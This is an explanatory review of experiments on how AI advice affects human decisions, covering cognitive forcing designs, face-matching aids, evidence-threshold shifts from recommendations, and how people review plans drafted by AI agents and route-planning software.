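Some people worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The remaining people used one of three forcing designs:

- Advice on request: the suggestion appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- First answer: the person answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
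- Delay: the person waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

The analysis covers 199 people, who each tried two designs. The table shows how often they correctly named the main source of carbohydrates and how often they named the wrong ingredient that the AI had suggested.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
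| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without any AI still did far better on those meals. On the harder measure, which also required choosing the best replacement, the designs raised right answers for those meals from 3 to 9 percent. The three designs did not differ significantly.

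Accuracy over all meals did not improve, which suggests that forcing designs led people to get more meals wrong when the AI was right. The paper gives no separate figures for those meals, but they can be estimated from its table. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, people who saw its advice immediately must have been right on about 72 percent of the others, and people with forcing designs on about 67 percent. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest.

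On these figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the aid is wrong in more than about 21 percent of cases, or 5 / (5 + 19). If the aid were wrong in 5 percent of cases, the same gains and losses would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. The 5-point loss is uncertain, since it comes from rounded averages and could be due to chance. But a designer who adds a forcing step to a very accurate aid should at least check how often people then reject its right answers.

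### Dislike of the forcing designs

The ratings only weakly support Miller's statement that participants liked the forcing designs least. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with immediate advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Both ratings were well above the 3.13 from people who had no AI. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but did not find the task more difficult.

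The stronger evidence for dislike is a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the systems they trusted and liked least. Buçinca and colleagues read this as a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it works. But performing well could also have caused the dislike, because someone who catches an AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less and want less of it.

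The researchers also tested whether forcing helps people more if they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". They measured it with four questions and split participants into two halves by score. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the main source of carbohydrates from 8 to 29 percent in the high-scoring half and from 9 to 26 percent in the low-scoring half. The share who gave the complete answer, including the replacement, rose from 2 to 11 percent in the high-scoring half and from 3 to 6 percent in the low-scoring half, though that last rise could be due to chance.

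Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing designs mostly benefit people who already enjoy thinking hard, and who did better at the task anyway. The evidence comes mainly from the harder measure, since the gains on the easier one were nearly equal. The half of participants who most enjoyed thinking hard gained more, but they trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice. The other half rated the two about the same. The researchers suggest that people who enjoy thinking less might therefore accept a stricter design and benefit more from it.

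They also suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This might work because an aid that is wrong in 5 percent of all cases may be wrong in 30 percent of the cases where its confidence is low, which could be above the break-even rate for a delay or a required first answer. This depends on the aid's confidence predicting its errors well.

### Face matching with later advice

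Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested later advice with a much more accurate aid. Members of the public judged whether two photos showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 37 of the 40 pairs (92.5 percent). Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer next to the photos for half of the pairs and could request it for the other half. They requested it for only 27 percent of those. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People followed the advice more often when they had requested it than when it appeared automatically, and they were no better at catching its errors. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask when they are unsure, which would mean they get the advice when they are least able to judge it.

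In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer. For some pairs they also saw a similarity score for the two faces, and for others they could ask for one. They asked for the score in 20 percent of cases when the AI was wrong and 12 percent when it was right, so their suspicions had some basis. But people who asked were less likely to follow the AI, even when it was right. They seem to have asked because they doubted the AI's answer, and seeing the score did little to reduce that doubt.

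In the third experiment, 86 people first answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their answer. They also judged other pairs with the AI's answer next to the photos, and others with no advice.

| Final answer | Advice next to the photos | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Wrong although the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
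| Wrong in the same way as the AI | 2.1% | 2.8% |

People were more accurate with either kind of advice than with none, and the difference between the two kinds could be due to chance. In the condition where advice came after a disagreement, people's first answers were right about 88 percent of the time. The advice raised their accuracy by about 5 points, to just above the AI's 92.5 percent.

In this experiment, people who answered first made fewer errors in their final answers when the AI was right, and repeated more of its errors when it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues conclude the opposite, that later advice can reduce overreliance but increases underreliance. They base this on the pairs where people saw advice, which in the stricter design were only the pairs where people had already disagreed with the AI. People naturally accept advice less often if they see it only when they think it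 is wrong.

The extra repeated errors came mostly from pairs where a person and the AI made the same mistake, which happened on a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong. Because their answers matched, no advice appeared and the person had no prompt to reconsider. A system that gives advice only when its answer differs from the person's can't help with shared mistakes, and it may make people surer of them, since they can take the lack of advice for agreement.

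The design also makes the AI look less reliable. People disagreed with the AI on about 15 percent of pairs, and the AI was right on only about 64 percent of those. Someone who sees only the disagreements therefore sees advice that is wrong more than a third of the time, although the AI is wrong on only 7.5 percent of all pairs. That is good reason to be sceptical, and participants were. They kept 84 percent of their right answers when the AI disagreed (the RSR) and accepted 59 percent of its corrections to their wrong answers (the RAIR).

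Based on the meal experiment, people should do worse at this low error rate if they have to answer first, but Kokje and colleagues found no loss. This may be because the face-matching system pointed out each disagreement and otherwise did not intervene. The evidence on the AI's errors is limited, however, because each person saw only three wrong answers per design. The participants were also not professionals, who might handle disagreements differently. The clinicians in Everett and colleagues' study did no better when they gave their diagnosis before the language model than when they gave it after.

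### Evidence for and against the person's own idea

Miller objects that cognitive forcing only postpones the recommendation. A person who waits 30 seconds or answers first still ends up looking at one answer and the reasons for it, with no help in examining any other. He compares two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what he thinks is right and then defends it, as an AI with cognitive forcing still does after the delay. Prudence never names an answer and only comments on your ideas, as Miller's evaluative AI is meant to do.

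Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people at a talk to choose, and only three preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence of what people would choose at work. Miller expects experiments to show that people choose less effort and get worse results.

Miller's argument for Prudence starts from how people explain something surprising. They notice it, think of possible causes, look for evidence for and against each one, settle on the most plausible, and reopen the question if new evidence appears. An aid like Prudence supports the third step, where good decision-makers look for reasons they might be wrong. He cites Rudolph's (2003) study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one explanation did badly, and those who kept an open mind about all of them did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

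That finding favours Prudence over both a menu and a single recommendation. A list of five diagnoses forces a physician to keep an open mind but doesn't help her test any of them. The finding also explains why Miller, unlike some supporters of cognitive forcing, doesn't want designers to suppress quick intuition. An expert's first idea is often good, and the purpose of the aid is to test it.

He suggests several ways to build such an aid. The physician could pick the findings she considers important, and the tool could show which diagnoses they support. She could instead name the evidence for her diagnosis, and the tool could show the strongest evidence against that diagnosis and other diagnoses that fit the same findings. A third version would let her decide alone and interrupt only if it strongly disagreed, much like the stricter face-matching design.

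One technique he mentions is the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a finding favours one hypothesis over another. It starts from a ratio:

how often the finding occurs if the hypothesis is true / how often it occurs if the alternative is true

The weight is the logarithm of this ratio, so the weights of independent findings can be added. In the invented example of the man with chest pain, his findings are 12.5 times as common with an aortic dissection as with a heart attack, so an evidence display would show strong support for a dissection.

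But a heart attack is about 33 times as common as a dissection among patients with chest pain, so a heart attack remains about 2.7 times as likely. A physician who looked only at the evidence would overestimate the chance of dissection, and one who looked only at the ranking might ignore the dissection. She has to combine the evidence with how common each cause is and how bad it would be to miss it. An aid without a verdict leaves this to her, which is the purpose of the design and its main risk.

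Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, but he argues that they would have more control over an aid like Prudence and that it would fit how they already reason. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort leads to a less hopeful prediction. An aid that never gives an answer stops people from saving effort by accepting one, but it can't make them read the evidence it shows.

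In *AI help me think but for myself*, an early study of systems built on similar ideas, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two AIs in an investment task. One responded to people's own reasoning and extended it, and the other recommended what to do. The AI that extended people's reasoning fitted their thinking better and led to slightly better results, while the recommending AI gave them more new ideas and took less effort. Both results are plausible, since an aid that starts from what a person already thinks is less likely to bring up something she has overlooked.

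*Criticality*, from the software company Tableau, describes a tool that finds evidence on each claim in a person's reasoning and labels it as supporting, neutral or contradictory. People wrote better justifications for their decisions with the tool than with ChatGPT 5 Pro, but only 13 people took part, and better justifications don't necessarily mean better decisions.

### Recommendations and the evidence threshold

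Miller and Michaela Benk ran a larger test for *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), in which 290 people in Britain solved word puzzles. Each puzzle showed 16 words, some of them misleading, and participants judged whether a particular theme was present. If they said yes, they also picked out the words that belonged to it. The advice came from answers that GPT-4 had written beforehand, which the researchers selected so that the advice was right 70 percent of the time. Participants did ten training puzzles with feedback and then ten test puzzles without it.

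The five groups differed only in what the screen offered. The table shows each group's evidence threshold, c. For every group except the control, c is the control group's estimate plus that group's estimated difference from it. A higher c means people needed more evidence before saying the theme was there.

| What people saw | Evidence threshold c |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1.16 |
| Evidence and uncertainty, no recommendation | 1.07 |
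| Recommendation | 0.97 |
| Recommendation, with tools to explore other interpretations | 0.95 |
| Recommendation, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | 0.82 |

All three groups with a recommendation had a clearly lower threshold than the control group, but the group with evidence alone did not. Accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups, and neither did sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell puzzles with the theme from puzzles without it. People with evidence alone took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while people with only a recommendation took 28.9.

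Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias because comparing accuracy would not reveal it. They give the example of two forensic analysts who search thousands of files for a suspect. If recommendations make one analyst accept weaker evidence of a match, she will accuse more innocent people than her colleague, even if both are right equally often overall.

The tools for exploring other interpretations did not undo the shift when the screen also showed a recommendation. This fits Miller's view that the recommendation itself is the problem. The shift was largest with the explanation, which fits the experiments in which explanations made people accept more advice without making them better at judging it.

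The claim that evidence alone avoids the shift is less well supported. The threshold with evidence alone was 0.09 below the control group's, which could be chance, and the threshold with a plain recommendation was 0.19 below, which probably isn't. But that doesn't show that the two displays differ from each other. By a rough calculation from the reported errors, the 0.10 gap between them is less than two standard errors, so it could also be chance. Only the gap between evidence alone and a recommendation with an explanation is clearly too large to be chance.

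### Is a lower threshold worse?

A neutral observer, who says yes and no equally readily, has a c of 0. People without AI had a c of 1.16, so they were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. Saying yes also meant picking out the supporting words, and this extra work may have added to their caution. Recommendations moved people towards neutral, but every group was still far on the cautious side.

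To illustrate the effect of such a shift, suppose that people have a d′ of 1 and see 100 puzzles with the theme and 100 without it.

| Threshold c | Themes found (of 100) | False yeses (of 100) | Right answers (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (no AI) | 25 | 5 | 120 |
| 0.82 (recommendation with explanation) | 37 | 9 | 128 |

With the lower threshold, people find 12 more themes but also give 4 more false yeses. If both kinds of error are equally bad, people with the recommendation are better off. A net gain of 8 correct answers in 200 would be hard to detect in an experiment with ten test puzzles per person, so equal accuracy in the data doesn't rule it out.

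The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. When half of the cases are real signals, signal detection theory gives it as

best c = ln(k) / d′

where k is how many times worse a false yes is than a missed signal. With a d′ of 1, a threshold of 1.16 is best if a false yes is about 3.2 times as bad, and 0.82 is best if it is about 2.3 times as bad. For the forensic analysts, k is probably much higher than either, since a false accusation can ruin a life, and Benk and Miller are right to worry about them. For a physician who decides whether to scan a man for an aortic dissection, missing it is far worse than an unnecessary scan, so k is below 1 and even a threshold of 0.82 is much too cautious. Real signals are also rarer than one in two in both examples, which pushes the best threshold up again.

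A shift in c also doesn't have to mean that people lowered their standards. In the invented figures, a person without AI says yes to about 15 percent of the puzzles, although half of them contain the theme. If the aid says yes more often than she does, accepting its answers will make her say yes more often, and her measured threshold will fall. This would happen even if she judged the words as strictly as before and gave the advice exactly the weight it deserved. If the aid says yes less often than she does, her measured threshold will rise. An experiment could tell the two explanations apart by varying how often the aid says yes while keeping its accuracy the same.

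The group that saw a plain recommendation and the group that saw a recommendation with an explanation both lowered their thresholds between the training and test puzzles. Benk and Miller interpret this as a moving anchor that reshapes people's strategy. Feedback in training can't be the whole reason, because the control group also got feedback and its thresholds did not change. But only people who saw recommendations could learn from the feedback that the advice was usually right, which is a sound reason to say yes more readily when the AI does.

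Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. People who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity (d′) but not a different threshold (c). The participants were members of the public, though, so this compares more and less knowledgeable amateurs. The result also shows only that knowledge didn't change the threshold on average. To show that experts shift as much as novices, the researchers would have to report how far each group's threshold fell when a recommendation appeared.

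### What people learn

Withholding the recommendation could help people later even if it changes nothing at first. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), by Gajos and Lena Mamykina, studied incidental learning, the knowledge people pick up in passing while an aid helps them make decisions. Kokje and colleagues cite it for the idea that people who see advice alongside the case may engage with the case only superficially.

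In the word puzzles, sensitivity rose from training to test in all five groups, most among people who had evidence without a recommendation. Benk and Miller suggest that a recommendation discourages the effort people need to improve their own judgement. The extra 20 seconds per puzzle may explain some of the gain, since spending longer on a puzzle gives people more practice. However, sensitivity did not differ reliably between the groups overall, and ten puzzles are too few to show whether the advantage would grow.

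People may not notice such a gain. Buçinca and colleagues describe research in which students preferred easy, passive lessons and thought they had learned more from them, although tests showed they had learned more from demanding ones. Someone who compares two aids after a week may likewise prefer the one that gives her answers. A hospital that wants its trainees to recognise a dissection unaided would have to test them without the aid.

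## Presenting plans drafted by AI

Benk and Miller could grade every answer in their experiment, because each word puzzle either contained the theme or didn't. Plans are harder to grade. Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks with software tools, to arrange a week in Japan, and it drafts ten steps covering flights, hotels and sights. Nobody can list every possible trip to Japan, so the designer can't calculate how often a menu of plans would include the best one. Even if the traveller enjoys the trip, she probably won't find out whether another plan would have been better.

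Reviewing a plan also requires many judgements at once. If each step of a ten-step plan has a 95 percent chance of being right, and errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60 percent of the time. A reviewer who fixes half of the wrong steps without spoiling any right ones raises this to 78 percent. But nothing on the screen shows the reviewer that a step is missing.

### Pilots and a computed route

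Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied a planning task of this kind. They gave 30 airline pilots four simulated flights that had run into bad weather, and each pilot had to choose a new route. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning program:

- Sketching only: the pilot drew a route on a map point by point, and the program calculated its fuel use and arrival time.
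- Constraints: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and the program found the shortest route within them.
- Automatic route: the pilot had all these tools, and the program also showed its own route at the start, calculated to avoid all turbulence and rain.

| Pilots out of ten who... | Sketching only | Constraints | Automatic route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: flew the program's route north of the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
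| Case 2: flew the slower way, south of the storm | 4 | At most 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: flew the program's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

In the first case every pilot went north, but six of the ten who sketched stayed further from the storm than the program's route did. Layton and colleagues attribute this to drawing the route leg by leg, because the pilot has to decide when to stop going around the storm and turn towards the destination. To do so, he zooms in, sees how close the shorter leg runs to the storm, and wonders whether the forecast could be wrong. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the other versions looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine. All the routes were reasonable, so this case shows only that the program changed what pilots thought about.

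The computed route helped in the second case. Going south used about 3 percent more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer because of headwinds. Three of the pilots who sketched never looked at the wind map.

The researchers chose the third case because the program handled it badly. It treated the forecast as certain and sent the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. A route to the west was clearly better. Nine of the ten pilots who were shown the program's route early and automatically still worked out routes in more than one direction. But several of them treated the program's route as the default. They rejected the western route only because part of it had moderate turbulence, then went back to the program's route without questioning it as closely. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

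With ten pilots in each group, the evidence that the AI's advice influenced pilots is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The difference in the first case was far too large to be due to chance. In the third case, the difference was between one pilot and four, and a gap that large would arise about three times in ten even if the versions were equally safe. Pilots who sketched their own routes could also choose badly. One drew the poor eastern route, and another drew a route that used 24 percent more fuel than the western one.

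### Approving and editing an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a similar test with a language model. An agent using GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, drafted a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. The 248 online participants each did six tasks. Only some could edit the plan before the agent started. The researchers also varied whether participants approved each action during execution.

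The plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. The table averages over the groups that did and did not approve each action. "Trusted the plan" is the share of people without editing tools who said they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct outcome, no editing | Correct outcome, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros, then sell dollars | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 11% |
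| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 75% | 70% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 43% | 44% |
| Change weekday alarms | Sound | 96% | 92% | 78% |
| Book a return flight | Sound | 85% | 94% | 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 15% | 12% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans as often as the sound ones, about 87 percent of the time. Some of this trust was reasonable, because the flawed credit-card plan still worked in three runs out of four. The currency plan could never work because it put two transactions into one step. The agent performs only one action per step, so it always skipped one. The tutorial had explained this rule, but 84 percent of people trusted the plan.

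Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing clearly changed the outcome of only two tasks, rescuing a few of the currency transactions but making the alarm task fail more often. Averaged over the three tasks of each kind, editing raised the success rate by two or three percentage points for flawed plans and lowered it by six or seven for sound ones. On these rough figures, letting people edit would raise overall success only if well over half of the plans were flawed. This fits the arithmetic for the ten-step plan. If the reviewer who fixes half of the wrong steps also spoils 2 percent of the right ones, the share of faultless plans falls from 78 to 64 percent, barely above the 60 percent before her review.

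Approving each action helped in the task about a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request when it carried the plan out, and people couldn't have foreseen this by reading the plan. Among people who had not edited the plan, the success rate was 23 percent when they approved each action and 6 percent when they did not. Across all six tasks, neither editing the plan nor approving each action clearly improved outcomes, and doing both made the work more demanding.

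Current agents make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the success rates in the table are out of date. The finding on trust may last longer, since a better model's flawed plans probably look at least as plausible. But the participants were spending imaginary money, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and people spending real money might check more carefully.

### What an approval rate can show

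A company that runs an agent can easily count how often users approve the agent's plans or permission requests, but this count, like any acceptance rate, can't show whether users approved the right ones. Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues trusted flawed plans as readily as sound ones, so a high approval rate from them would have been poor evidence that the plans were good.

To find out whether users really review plans, the company needs to know which plans were flawed. It could have specialists grade a random sample of approved and rejected plans, or give users practice tasks that contain known errors. It could then compare how often users approve flawed plans and sound ones.

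### Questions about assumptions

Cognitive forcing might make people read a plan before they approve it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 online participants, who reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written beforehand for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant steps.

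Participants rated how ready the work was, did their group's exercise, then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The control group only clicked a button to proceed. One group had to choose a step and identify the assumptions behind it. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth group did both.

People who questioned assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who asked "what if" missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Overall effort was about the same in all four groups. People who did both exercises found them more helpful than people who did only one, but did not catch significantly more errors.

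The paper concludes that questioning assumptions reduces overreliance, but a benefit over an ordinary approval button remains unproven, and the paper's statistics are hard to reconcile. An analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks reverses the order of the groups in the raw results, with 33 percent accuracy for people who questioned assumptions, 52 percent for the control group and 58 percent for people who asked "what if". In the same analysis, people judged flawed plans more accurately than sound ones, while in the raw results they did worse on flawed plans. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had counted wrong judgements as right ones. Adjusted accuracy would then be 67 percent for people who questioned assumptions and 48 percent for the control group, a substantial benefit. But the paper presents the two analyses as consistent and mentions no such mistake.

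The assumptions exercise also gave people extra information about the plan. GPT-4o wrote the possible assumptions for each step, while the "what if" questions came from a fixed template. A hint in one of those assumptions could have helped people find the error.

In separate interviews with 12 people, only four read the plan before the draft, and five went straight to it. The exercises sent people back to steps they had skipped, which may be their most useful effect, since many people seem to treat a plan as just an introduction to the result.

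### One plan or several

These experiments, and those on diagnoses, photos and bail, suggest some design choices for planning tools. The evidence for a choice is strong if several experiments tested it and their results agree, weak if only one tested it or the results conflict, and extrapolated if it comes from other kinds of task or from reasoning about causes.

A tool should show a single plan when it plans better than its users do and mistakes are easy to undo. There is strong evidence that people gain from advice on single answers when it is much more accurate than they are, even if they seldom catch its errors. The evidence for plans is weak, though the computed route saved pilots time in the second case, and editing sound plans tended to make them worse.

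Offering several plans makes more sense when the best one depends on what the user values. In the pilots' fourth case, 17 of the 30 took the shorter route north of a storm and 10 took the longer route south because the storm was moving north, and neither choice was wrong. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should find the best route of each kind, here one north and one south, and let the pilot compare them. They did not test this, so the support for offering several plans is extrapolated, and they warn that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

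The plans should differ in approach, not only in detail. If three drafts each had a 60 percent chance of being faultless and their errors were unrelated, at least one would be faultless 94 percent of the time. The chance is lower when one model writes all three, because if it misunderstands what the traveller wants, all three will share the mistake. A near-copy of one plan can also act as a decoy that makes that plan look better. Two or three plans are probably enough, since each takes far longer to read than the name of a disease. This number is also extrapolated, mainly from the finding that people choose better from shorter lists of labels.

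A tool should rank plans only if it can name the criterion, such as the lowest cost. The radiologists' choices from GPT-4's lists are good evidence that people are drawn to the first option, but applying this to plans is an extrapolation. Where the choice depends on values, the tool can show the same few facts for every plan and let the user weigh them. The pilots' program did this by listing time, fuel and distance for each route side by side. A ranking by fuel would have hidden the forecast's uncertainty, which mattered more than fuel in the third case.

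### Goals, drafts and questions first

A tool that asks for the user's goals before planning can rule out plans she would never accept. The evidence on whether this also makes her check the result is weak and mostly negative. In the first case, pilots who set their own limits on turbulence and rain took the program's route as readily as pilots who were shown it automatically. In the third case, three of those who set limits took the poor route.

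The evidence for asking users to draft a plan first is weak. Pilots who sketched a plan first thought more about uncertainty, but four of the ten chose the slower route in the second case. Experiments on answering before seeing advice conflict. Forcing designs helped people catch errors in the meal task, but clinicians did no better when they gave their diagnosis before seeing the model's.

A less demanding option is to ask the user for only the part of the plan where her judgement matters most. The sketching pilots became cautious at one fork in the route, where they had a close view of the storm. A planning tool could find the step that depends most on an uncertain assumption, show the relevant information, and ask the user to decide that step before it completes the rest. For the trip to Japan, this might be whether to book a non-refundable hotel before her leave is confirmed. Nobody has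 tested this design, and it is an extrapolation from a single case.

There is also only weak evidence that asking users questions about a finished plan helps. If a designer does include them, a question about what one step assumes is probably better than asking users to imagine failures, and adding more questions seems to help little. For actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, the tool should ask again just before it acts. The evidence for this is also weak, because it comes mainly from the trip to Japan, where the plan gave no sign of the later error.

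### What the plan leaves out

The program left out the western route in the pilots' third case because its default settings allowed no turbulence or rain. When pilots relaxed the limits to light turbulence and light rain, it suggested that route. The program could have displayed a line stating that a western route existed, that the default limits had excluded it, and that all the routes assumed a correct forecast.

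A planning tool should therefore name the main approaches it rejected, the rule that excluded each one, and the assumptions it could not check. No experiment has tested this recommendation, which is extrapolated from the behaviour of the radiologists and photo-labellers who seemed to treat a list of options as complete. A general warning that other plans may exist would probably help less, because it applies to every plan and gives the user nothing to look for. The tool's account can also be incomplete, because the tool can't name an approach it never considered.

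### Ways to leave the menu

In the wildfire game that Straitouri and colleagues designed, people who had to choose from a strict menu did better than people or the AI alone. The game had a fixed set of actions and a score, so the designers could measure how much choice gave the best results. Most planning tasks have neither, so a designer can't measure what a menu misses or justify forbidding everything else. People therefore need a way to reject all the plans and write their own. This is an extrapolation, but the pilots' third case shows how a strict menu could do harm. A pilot restricted to the program's default route would have had to fly between the storms.

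Letting users edit a plan freely risks making it worse, as happened with the alarm plans. A tool can reduce this risk by working out the consequences of each change before anyone acts on it. The pilots' program recalculated fuel and arrival time for every route they drew, and the agent could have warned users when one step contained two transactions. A tool could also show the edited plan next to the original and let the user go back. The evidence that people need such help is weak because it comes from one experiment with an old model, and the remedies are extrapolated.

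Rejecting the tool's plans should not take more effort or carry more risk of blame for the user than accepting a bad one. If an employee needs two clicks to approve a plan and a written justification to reject it, she will approve plans she doubts. She may also expect more blame if her own plan fails than if the tool's does. An organisation can treat the two choices equally by recording what the tool showed her, including the approaches it ruled out, and by asking for a short reason for some approvals as well as rejections. This is an extrapolation from the bail decisions in Kentucky, where even the small effort of giving a reason may have kept some judges from departing from the recommendation.
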